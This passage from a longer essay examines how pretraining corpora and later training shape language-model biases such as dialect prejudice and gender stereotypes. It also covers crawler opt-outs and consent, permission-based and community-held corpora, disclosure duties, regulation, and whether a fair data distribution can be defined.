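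Models with the same base resembled each other in their biases more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping explains most of the variation. The two base models also have different architectures, so the result can't be attributed to the pretraining mix alone. Some biases hardly showed before fine-tuning. OLMo's score on one measure of belief bias, which is letting prior beliefs affect whether an argument seems valid, rose from 0.00 to 0.53 with fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates hidden tendencies and fine-tuning brings them out.

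Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo 3, through every stage of training. They gave it thousands of requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". The fine-tuned version answered "Monarch" 30 times out of 30, and still chose it in 93% of cases when the request was reworded, for example as a question about a picture for a birthday invitation. They call a preference that persists in this way deep. The model's preference for 42 as a random number is shallow, because it gave that answer 73% of the time when asked directly but only 13% of the time when the request was reworded.

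Deep biases, which persist when a request is reworded, affected 9.8% of requests in the base model and 12.6% at the end of post-training. Shallow biases, which depend on the wording, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The fine-tuned model's most persistent preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least persistent. So most of the stable preferences seem to date from pretraining, while post-training added many shallow ones.

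Further training can reduce an old bias, however. Vo and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on just 60 of these requests, each paired with a variety of good answers. Across the whole set, deep biases fell from 10.8% to 6.3% and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. These are almost identical proportional reductions, at 42% and 41%, although Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove because they fell by fewer percentage points. Instructing the model to vary its answers cut deep biases by only 15% and shallow ones by 23%. Butterflies are an easy case, though, since nobody has a stake in the answer.

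Gender stereotypes seem harder to change. In the stories about workers that Gadhia and colleagues collected, post-training made the characters more likely to be women but left the differences between occupations largely in place. They report that *How far can bias go?* found much the same in an earlier OLMo model, where instruction tuning reduced some disparities but preserved the stereotypes. They also checked whether the fine-tuning data could explain the shift towards women. The data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and linked most of the 15 occupations mainly with men, yet fine-tuning on it more than doubled the odds that a worker was a woman. A developer therefore can't tell from word counts alone whether post-training data will cancel out a skew in the pretraining corpus.

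### Toxic text that made correction easier

Li and colleagues found a case in which adding bad text to the pretraining corpus led to a better-behaved model. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on about 20 billion tokens of C4, the filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed while raising 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and trained each version twice.

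They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, where the developer finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and shifts the model away from it as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts, many of which are hostile to minorities.

| Correction | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
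| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model whose pretraining data included 4chan was more toxic than the other model before correction but less toxic after any of the corrections, though only slightly so after ordinary fine-tuning. The weak-steering row is the fairest comparison of steered models, because weak steering left the two almost equal in their general ability to predict text, while strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability considerably more.

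Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so a rare concept has to share dimensions with unrelated ones, and suppressing it damages those too. In a tiny artificial model, they found that a rare pattern became more distinct from the others as its share of the data rose. A model trained on plenty of abusive text should likewise represent abuse more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress.

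The experiment supports the part of the objection about judging the finished system, because someone auditing the two corpora or the two base models would have chosen the wrong one. But it is evidence against the idea that the mix stops mattering, since the same corrections worked much better after one mix than after the other.

Adding 4chan to every corpus on this evidence would be rash. The models were very small, and under steering the benefit shrank once 4chan's share passed 10%. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can run the more toxic model without the steering. The finding concerns text that a model should recognise and avoid producing, so it gives no reason to think that leaving out a community's ordinary writing would help.

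### A prejudice that survived correction

Post-training can also hide a problem without removing it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the same statements in African American Language (such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and in standard English. They asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race. The models linked African American Language with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of the dialect and 62.1% of speakers of standard English.

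Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. When they asked about African Americans explicitly, the average favourability of the models' descriptions rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When only the dialect suggested the speaker's race, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

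Those models are old, but newer ones still show the prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten open-weight models to judge possible tenants, neighbours and roommates from single sentences. On average, negative words such as "shady" were roughly 17% more likely after a sentence in the dialect than after the same sentence in standard English. The effect was small, only modestly larger than the differences produced by trivial details such as whether a person likes red or blue. But all ten models showed it when judging roommates, and nine did when judging neighbours.

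*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three post-trained models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated speakers of standard English as more articulate and more polite. The gaps grew when the models rated both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, they grew by about half. Dialect can affect simpler tasks too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models classify posts as positive or negative. The answer depended on the dialect for between 13% and 48% of the posts, even after excluding those whose label changed merely because of translation.

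These tests cover mostly open models, so we don't know how the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would do. They also don't prove that pretraining is the only source of the prejudice. Post-training could add to it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often mark down text in the dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the prejudice directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each dialect tweet the score the model had given its standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits. When it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. This was one attempt on a small model, and a larger effort might do better, but correcting a prejudice in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will be gone in another.

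### What later training can repair

Post-training works best on tone and stated opinions, where the model can already produce the alternative and the developer only has to make it more likely. Human feedback made descriptions of African Americans much kinder, and 60 requests were enough to make a model's choices noticeably more varied. Associations that show only indirectly, such as in how a model responds to a dialect or which gender it gives a fictional carpenter, have been harder to change, partly because developers often don't test for them.

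Missing knowledge is a different problem, because the model has no better answer for later training to favor. Abdullah and Orji found that the models' perplexity was 3.4 times as high on the dialect as on standard English. Some of that gap comes from the slang and irregular spelling of tweets, which are hard for any model to predict, but a gap is also what we would expect if the models were trained on little text in the dialect. Understanding a dialect doesn't remove prejudice against its speakers. In experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, larger models were better at predicting the dialect but more prejudiced against the people who speak it.

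Post-training can hardly fill such a gap, probably because its datasets are so much smaller. Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus takes up 4.05 terabytes and its set of example answers 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth as much. If a dialect made up 0.007% of the pretraining corpus, the share that Deas and colleagues found in RedPajama, the corpus would contain about 0.28 gigabytes of it. Devoting a tenth of the example answers to the dialect would add 0.3 gigabytes, bringing the total to only about 0.6. Raising the dialect's share of pretraining to 0.1% would provide about 4 gigabytes, more than the whole set of example answers.

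This is an inference from the amounts of data involved, since none of these experiments tried to teach a model a dialect or a body of facts that was rare in its pretraining data. A few good examples might teach the model more than their number suggests, especially for a dialect that shares most of its grammar with the standard language. A search tool can also supply some missing facts, but the web it searches has many of the same gaps.

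A developer who found such a gap could continue training the base model on billions of tokens of the missing variety. That would probably work, since Foroutan and colleagues found that languages added late in training did about as well as those included from the start. But this would still be a change to the pretraining mix, and the developer would still need to find the missing text.

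## Can fairness lie in who decides about the data?

On the procedural view, how a developer obtains text in a neglected dialect and decides how much of it to use matters more than the share that results. Residents of a town may never agree on how much to spend on roads, but many will accept a figure that an elected council set in public. A corpus could be legitimate in a similar way if the people who wrote the text agreed to its use, outsiders could inspect the corpus, and the people it affects had a say in what went into it.

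### Developers as archivists

Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, argue for treating data selection as a form of power and compare corpora with archives. Archivists judge which documents are worth keeping, which they call "appraisal". Modern public archives began as stores of state papers, so historians who later wanted to write about marginalised groups or everyday life often found nothing to work from. Archivists came to see these "silences" as partly their own doing.

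Developers appraise text too, mostly with classifiers and word lists. Desai and colleagues point out that a small number of people make these choices and seldom record their reasons, although the results can last for years. For example, academics built BookCorpus to train a model that compared sentences. Google then used it to train BERT, and other developers used it too. Critics later found objectionable content and probable copyright violations in it. The academics stopped distributing it, but copies are still available elsewhere.

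Desai and colleagues want developers to document what they exclude and why, provide tools for searching a corpus, and involve the people affected. Archivists of colonial records sometimes ask members of the groups described to help identify and annotate offensive language. A developer can't do this for billions of pages, but a community could help write the criteria for a filter that the developer applies automatically. African American readers might have spotted the problem with C4's list of bad words before Google used it.

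The comparison has limits. An archive can keep a racist letter with a note explaining it, and a reader can tell the two apart. In pretraining, training on the letter and training on the note adjust the same parameters, so good annotation doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the letter as the archivist would.

### Refusing the crawler

Consent is the simplest way to give writers a say. A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that each named crawler may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow these files, and many sites soon began using them to exclude it.

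*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It counted a domain as restricted if the domain completely barred the crawler of at least one organisation on a list of AI developers and web archives. Restricted domains supplied about 1% of the corpora's tokens in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

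Few of these sites barred every company. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while those that barred Meta held 4.1%. Owners have to name each crawler they want to keep out, and Longpre and colleagues think many don't know all the names. About 4.5% of sites barred crawlers that Anthropic says aren't its own, but not the one it uses. Many sites also restrict crawling or AI use in their terms of service, which most crawlers ignore. Counting those restrictions, 45% of C4 was off limits.

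Many popular sites still bar crawlers that collect training data. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites and could read the robots.txt files of 6,368. Of these, 16.8% barred GPTBot and 17.8% barred Common Crawl's crawler.

### What the refusals leave behind

Different kinds of sites refuse crawlers at very different rates, so refusals change a corpus's proportions as well as its size. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites barred GPTBot. The rate was 4.0% for shopping sites and 34.2% for news outlets. It also varied among news outlets, which the researchers grouped using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

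| News outlets rated as | Share barring GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High in factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed in factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low in factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Suppose half the text in a corpus comes from outlets rated high for factual reporting and half from outlets rated low, with every outlet supplying the same amount. If the developer respects these refusals, the corpus keeps 44.6% of the text from the reliable outlets and 96.3% of the text from the unreliable ones. The reliable outlets' share falls from 50% to 32%, although nobody chose to favour misinformation.

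The gap has grown quickly. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) report in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so stayed below 10%. They used the same ratings as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, so any errors in those ratings affect both studies.

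The effect on actual corpora is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that highly partisan sites supplied 27.7% of the tokens in a 2020 release of FineWeb and 31.0% in a 2025 release, but they don't claim that refusals caused the change. They also checked whether the educational quality of FineWeb's text had fallen and found that it had risen slightly. Older crawls may be offsetting the loss for now. More than 20% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu took from crawls before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. A developer who applies today's refusals to old crawls, as the Apertus team did, loses that text too.

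Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sampling to make up for refusals. If 55.4% of reliable outlets refuse, a developer could give the text of the remaining reliable outlets about 2.2 times its normal weight. This respects every refusal and restores the reliable outlets' share of the corpus. But the willing outlets would then represent those that refused, and they may cover different places and subjects.

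Developers with enough money can also buy the missing text. The Wall Street Journal's parent company has a licensing deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that since May 2026 the newspaper has barred all bots except more than 60 on an approved list, including three of OpenAI's. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now bar bots by default. Paying for text is fairer to publishers than taking it, but universities and small nonprofits can't match such prices, so the models trained on the best journalism may come from a handful of rich companies.

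### Whose decision is a refusal?

Consent matters because it expresses somebody's choice, but the writer of a page often had no part in the decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia. To find out who made the choice, he compared each site's files with the standard files that web platforms write for their customers.

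In Czechia, companies' default settings accounted for 78% of the opt-outs. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which apparently added an opt-out to its standard file in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet's file, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Across the companies Lawenda studied, defaults reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on themselves reached at most 2.1%.

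Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". It may protect shopkeepers who would object to AI training if they ever thought about it. But it also lets one company withdraw thousands of Czech pages from training in a single update, and it makes the lack of a block on other sites weak evidence that their owners agree. Even an owner who chooses deliberately may be choosing for other people, since site owners often don't hold the rights to what others have written there. A forum's owner can sell or block access to its members' posts, whatever the members prefer, and the people the posts describe have no say at all.

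Owners of small sites may also feel they can't refuse. *terms.txt (2026)*, a proposal for a better system of web permissions, cites the internet company Cloudflare as saying that such sites must either allow AI training or become harder to find. Popular sites in Lawenda's data opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. A famous newspaper can refuse and then negotiate, but readers may no longer find a community newsletter that refuses.

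### A corpus built on permission

Developers could instead leave out everything they lack clear permission to use. The Dutch project GPT-NL, funded by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, comes close to this. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project accepted only text that was out of copyright or that its owners had released for any use, including commercial use. The public corpus has 36.4 billion tokens of Dutch, alongside much larger amounts of English and program code.

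| Origin of the Dutch text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, parliaments, laws and courts | 24.6 billion | 68% |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch | 6.2 billion | 17% |
| Libraries and historical archives | 4.1 billion | 11% |
| Sentences generated from the Wikidata database | 1.3 billion | 4% |
| Web pages | 0.04 billion | 0.1% |
| Other, such as school materials | 0.15 billion | 0.4% |

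The documents of local councils and similar bodies alone make up 39%. This corpus therefore gives a model a lot of text about planning permission and very little conversational Dutch. The works from the archives are at least 100 years old, and some contain harmful language that the team kept for its historical value. The YouTube transcripts add a wider range of speakers, but only in English and Spanish.

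Wikipedia is missing because its licence requires anyone who adapts its text to share the result on the same terms. No court had settled whether a language model counts as an adaptation, so the team left Wikipedia out as a precaution. Instead, they used a program and a language model to turn Wikidata entries into Dutch sentences, such as one meaning "Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange".

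Requiring certainty about permission excluded most of the web text. An automatic search of Common Crawl found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens on pages that seemed to carry a Creative Commons licence, the standard kind for sharing work freely. But some of these licences were too restrictive, and others covered only the icons on a page. After the team dropped such pages and checked the largest sites by hand, about 1.5% of the tokens were left.

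In return, the public can see what is in the corpus and why. Each collection comes with a description and a risk assessment, and few commercial developers publish anything comparable. The team planned to repeat low-risk collections more often in training. It also inspected samples that its filters nearly rejected, partly because a language detector may score dialects as less Dutch.

Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the public corpus contains little recent information. They see the model mainly as a tool for interpreting documents that a user or search system supplies, which makes this less of a problem. The project also obtained about 25 billion more Dutch tokens under agreements with news publishers and others, and will publish only descriptions of them. So about two fifths of the model's Dutch text is private. The publishers agreed to its use on condition that outsiders can't read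 it, so a developer can't always satisfy the demands for consent and for openness with the same text.

### Data in a community's hands

Asking permission lets people withhold their text but gives them no influence over the rest of the corpus. The BigScience project went further with ROOTS, the corpus for its 2022 model BLOOM. More than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries took part, and volunteers contributed some of the sources. The corpus covered 59 languages, including programming languages, and the project released a tool for searching it. Desai and colleagues treat ROOTS as a partial example of what they have in mind. But the participants were researchers, who are not typical speakers of any language.

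Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has much more control over its data. In 2018 it invited Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, collected more than 300 hours of recordings in about ten days, and used them to build speech recognition for the language. It has declined to give the recordings to large technology companies. Its licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, allows only uses that benefit Māori people.

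This arrangement addresses a real worry, since a people whose language the state once discouraged may not want a foreign company to sell it back to them. But at 150 words a minute, 300 hours of speech is 2.7 million words, which is enough to adapt a speech recogniser but far too little to pretrain a large language model. Māori speakers who use a mainstream assistant will meanwhile get one that learned their language from whatever its developer found elsewhere. The community can reasonably decide that keeping control is worth getting worse answers from these assistants, but some of the members who get those answers may disagree.

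Participation also takes work, and Desai and colleagues warn that it can add to the burdens of already marginalised groups. Deas and colleagues needed three native speakers to check about a thousand texts. If every developer asked for such help with every corpus, the same few people would have to read a lot of caricature and abuse, perhaps unpaid. Desai and colleagues suggest that a community could instead build its own small corpus for one module of a larger model, which would be more manageable.

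### Disclosure when nobody knows the use

Disclosure requires less of the public than participation does, since outsiders need only be able to see what the developer did and object to it. But even disclosure is rare, and it isn't steadily improving. Islam and Zaman audited releases for 24 kinds of information about pretraining and found that the average release supplied 8.9. They also compared successive releases within ten model families. Later releases lost credit for 38 items that their predecessors had disclosed and gained credit for 28. For example, Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and each one's share, but Meta's later reports had no equivalent list.

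Releasing the data doesn't fully solve this. The 14 most open releases all gave outsiders access to training code and enough information about the data to reproduce it, but none described the data's mix of languages fully enough to meet the audit's standard. An outsider with the right skills could work out the mix from the files, but a speaker of Amharic who wants to know how much Amharic a model was trained on probably couldn't.

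Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that regulators should ask mainly for information, because fairness depends on context and the company that supplies a general-purpose model often doesn't know how others will use it. They doubt that carefully selecting training data can guarantee fairness. For instance, a model trained to avoid racist language might be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a house.

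The proposal divides the work between providers, who supply models, and deployers, who build them into products. Providers would disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields, and would pay for research into how training choices affect later results. Deployers would report what people use the system for, how it adapts to each user, and, with safeguards, which social groups its users belong to. Deployers would also test the system before and after release.

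Such records would give a developer some of the information needed to set mixture weights by results, such as the share of users who speak a given dialect. Like usage logs, though, they would miss people who gave up on the model. Raman and colleagues also warn that collecting group labels can endanger people such as non-citizens, and that disclosure alone doesn't make anyone act on the information. Their list includes less about the corpus itself, although they support documenting datasets. A public list of a model's business customers, for example, wouldn't show how much of its training text was in Yoruba.

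### Rules for data and rules for outputs

Governments can require some of these steps. Some of their rules apply to the training data, and others apply to the model's output.

| Rule | Applies to | Governs | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Data | Data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models | Data | A public summary of training content, and a policy for respecting opt-outs |
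| US executive order, July 2025 | Language models that federal agencies buy | Outputs | Truthful and ideologically neutral answers |
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public | Both | Lawful and diverse data, and content that upholds official values |

Article 10 requires representative data, and the developer of a tool that ranks job applicants in the Netherlands can check for this by comparing its data with the people who apply for jobs there. Raman and colleagues note that early drafts would have required data to be free of errors and complete, and that the final text requires this only as far as possible. Article 53 sets no standard of representativeness for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose to measure against. The official template for the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but not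 mixture weights. A developer could therefore comply fully even if its corpus contained almost no Maltese, an official language of the EU.

The difference matters most when someone builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. A company that builds a hiring tool this way can check its fine-tuning examples, but it usually can't inspect the pretraining corpus, where prejudice against a dialect may have started.

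The duties in Article 53 have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

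The opt-outs come from a 2019 EU copyright directive, which lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". The law is written as if each rightholder makes a choice, but Lawenda notes that it is still unsettled whether a platform's default counts as one.

The American order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only truth-seeking models that don't favour an ideology. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how to write this into contracts and what documents to request from sellers. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning training documents. A seller could use a corpus that leans left, as Olmo 3's does, as long as the model's answers met the requirements. Developers can therefore correct a skew wherever it's easiest,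 and the choice of a political scale is left to the agency.

China's measures regulate training data more closely. Providers must use lawful sources, obtain consent for personal information, and take steps to prevent discrimination when they select training data. A 2024 technical standard required them to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, 96% of which had to pass. The measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". They show that close public control of training data is feasible, but also why control by just any public authority can't satisfy the procedural view, since a government that chooses the data can choose what people will hear about the government.

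### When a fair procedure fails someone

The philosopher John Rawls drew a distinction that helps to test the procedural answer. If people bet freely and nobody cheats, the result is fair whoever wins, because there is no other standard for who should have the money. A criminal trial does have a separate standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

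Some choices about training data, such as what share of a corpus should be poetry, are like the bets. Nobody can say what the right share is, so an open decision by a well-chosen group may be as good an answer as there is. Other choices are like the trial, because they can fail someone no matter how many people approved the corpus. For example, a model might misread a patient's question about a prescription because the question is in a dialect.

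A perfectly representative vote could produce this failure. If a filter helped most users but harmed the few who speak a certain dialect, and everyone voted in their own interest, the filter would pass easily. The dialect's speakers might persuade the others, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will.

Real participants would seldom be so representative. Raman and colleagues note that volunteer projects such as Wikipedia have struggled to recruit people from marginalised groups. Those who take part tend to have free time, a good internet connection and confidence in writing, and such people are already well represented in web text. A consultation could therefore repeat the corpus's gaps while making them look publicly approved.

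Giving each group a veto would protect small groups but could leave everyone worse off. A newspaper that is the main source of good prose in a small language might refuse to let developers use its articles. That would be within its owners' rights, but its readers would then get a model that writes their language badly. Fairness includes both the writers' consent and the users' need for a working model, and no voting rule removes the conflict between them.

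A more promising arrangement would let people decide the shares but guarantee each group a minimum level of performance, much as a constitution limits what a majority can do. A group that the model serves badly could use its test scores to reopen the decision. The developer would then need both a fair procedure and a standard for results, and someone would still have to decide which groups get their own score.

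## Is a fair distribution well defined for a model with no fixed use?

People who vote on the shares in a corpus, or who set a minimum performance for each group, need some idea of what would make a corpus fairer. Critics who say that "a fair distribution" isn't well defined for a model with no fixed use could be making any of four claims.

The phrase "fair distribution" could have no meaning here, like "a mile north of the North Pole". It could have several meanings, as "representative" does, so that people who seem to disagree are discussing different things. People could also be discussing the same thing but disagree on moral grounds about what fairness requires, as they do about fair wages. Or the phrase could describe a clear goal that nobody can reach, such as a corpus with a billion words of Warlpiri, an Australian language with far less written text than that.

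If the phrase "fair distribution" is meaningless, developers should stop using it. If it is ambiguous, they should say which sense they intend. If people disagree morally about which distribution is fair, they need arguments, or a fair way of deciding despite the disagreement. If a fair distribution is unreachable, it can still be a useful goal, because a developer can get closer to it.

### Disputes about values and disputes about measurement

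In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a distinction from social science that helps separate these claims. Nobody can observe a person's socioeconomic status directly, so researchers infer it from income, wealth, education or occupation. Jacobs and Wallach call the status a construct and the formula used to infer it an operationalisation. Income alone is a poor operationalisation, since a student from a rich family may earn very little.

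Fairness is also a construct, but Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, which vary with context and sometimes conflict. People who share an understanding may still disagree about how to measure it, but those whose understandings differ disagree about values, which better measurement won't resolve. Jacobs and Wallach argue that most debates about fairness formulas are really about values, and that holding them in mathematical terms shuts out the people they affect.

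Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in group X reoffend and 20 of 100 in group Y. In each group, a program flags 80% of the people who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

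| | Flagged, and reoffend | Flagged, but don't reoffend | All who don't reoffend | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Group Y | 16 | 4 | 80 | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group X is four times as likely to be flagged. Someone has to decide which of these facts matters more. The dispute over whether arrests are a good measure of crime, by contrast, is about measurement.

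Research could settle some disputes about corpora but not others. Two developers who want equal amounts of Thai and English may disagree about whether to count tokens, characters or sentences, and research on how much meaning each unit carries in each language could settle the matter. It could not settle whether Icelandic should get as much text as Gujarati, because that depends on whether languages or speakers should count equally.

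The word "fair" can have a meaning even though people disagree about it. For example, people with very different ideas of fairness can agree that a filter is unfair if it removes a community's writing without making the model better for anyone.

### The argument that fair models are impossible

Anthis and colleagues go further and conclude that general fairness is impossible for a large language model. The main part of their argument is roughly as follows.

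1. The standard definitions of fairness apply to a model that does some task for some population.
2. A general-purpose model has no identifiable target population.
3. Different uses require the model to keep or ignore different facts about people.
4. A system made of fair parts may still be unfair.
5. So nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't develop the argument mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid it. They also combine two of the four claims by arguing that some definitions don't logically extend to general-purpose models and that others do but are infeasible in practice. Only the definitions that don't extend would leave fairness undefined.

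The missing population causes problems beyond comparisons between groups. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, but nobody has a measure of similarity that suits every use. A doctor would consider two people with the same illness similar, while a landlord might consider them very different. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same result if they had belonged to another group. Checking this requires a causal account of how group membership affects everything else about the person, which is difficult to produce even for one task.

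However, a model with no single agreed population can still have many possible ones. For example, researchers could test whether an assistant explains fractions as well to pupils in Lagos as to pupils in Toronto. The lack of a single agreed population therefore supports the claim that "fair" has many meanings, one for each population and use, rather than none.

A bank and a doctor need the same model to keep or ignore different facts, which is a strong objection to scrubbing sensitive attributes from the corpus. If a developer removed every attribute that might be sensitive in some setting, the model would have little left to learn from. Google ran into a related problem in February 2024, when its Gemini model varied the race and gender of people in images even when users asked for historical soldiers and politicians who were almost all men of European descent.

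The premise counts less against a model that learns such facts and uses them only where they are relevant. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better on questions about group differences when they first had to decide whether the difference mattered. Anthis and colleagues themselves think models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in any context, though they warn that relying on this too early could make things worse.

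They base the premise about parts and wholes on *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), which studies systems built from fair components. Suppose Ann and Beth are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advert half the time. A grocery company, which always outbids the employer, bids for Ann 80% of the time and for Beth 20%, because Ann buys more groceries. Each advertiser treats people fairly for its own purpose, but Ann sees the job advert only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time, while Beth sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

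Dwork and Ilvento also give a remedy, in which the website first picks an advertiser at random and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its advert. If it picks each advertiser half the time, each woman sees the job advert 25% of the time. So a system built from fair components isn't necessarily fair, but a designer can make it fair by combining them carefully.

A corpus is likewise only one part of an assistant, alongside post-training, the company's instructions and perhaps a search tool. A fair corpus therefore doesn't guarantee a fair assistant, and toxic text can help produce a better one, as 4chan posts did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. This is a good reason to judge the whole system, but it doesn't show that every system must be unfair to someone.

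### What the theorem proves

To support the stronger claim, Anthis and colleagues cite a theorem from Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. The theorem concerns a designer who turns each person x into a set of features F(x), called a representation, and hands the features to someone else. That user sees only the features and chooses a rule h that answers yes (1) or no (0), for instance to a loan application. There are two groups, A and D, and the rule's unfairness is the difference between their rates of approval:

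gap(h) = |P(h = 1 | A) − P(h = 1 | D)|.

A gap of zero is called demographic parity. The designer wants any rule built on the features to have a small gap, even if the user who builds it is trying to discriminate.

Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful features can guarantee this for every population. Any rule that approves some people and rejects others must approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population of only people like these two, the rule approves all of one group and none of the other. For example, a bank might lend only to people with savings. If half of each group has savings, the gap in approval rates is zero. At a branch where every applicant from A has savings and no applicant from D does, the same rule has a gap of 100 percentage points.

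Knowing the population helps with demographic parity but not with every definition. Equalised odds requires a rule to wrongly accept and wrongly reject people at the same rates in both groups. Take two different tasks on one known population, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree, where the groups' success rates differ on at least one task. Lechner and colleagues' main theorem says that no features can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also ensure that every rule built on them satisfies equalised odds for both. Features that reveal exactly who will repay would let a university choose students by their ability to repay, and that rule, or its counterpart at the bank, would make different rates of error in the two groups. (The proof passes over a trivial exception. If one task simply reverses the answers of the other, each rule is wrong about everyone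 in both groups, so the error rates are equal.)

Lechner and colleagues explain that in most, if not all, earlier papers reporting success in designing fair representations, the designer had access to the population on which fairness would later be judged. EU law avoids the problem of an unknown population by tying representative data to a system's intended purpose. The later paper *Fair Representation* (2021) offers more hope for unknown tasks. Its method guarantees that several definitions of group fairness are met at least approximately, and met exactly if they don't conflict.

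A model trained on a corpus produces a representation in this sense, though the corpus itself is not one. A company can feed a résumé into the model and build a hiring tool on the internal numbers that result. The theorem applies to those numbers, so no choice of corpus can make them useful for hiring and also impossible to misuse in any population of applicants.

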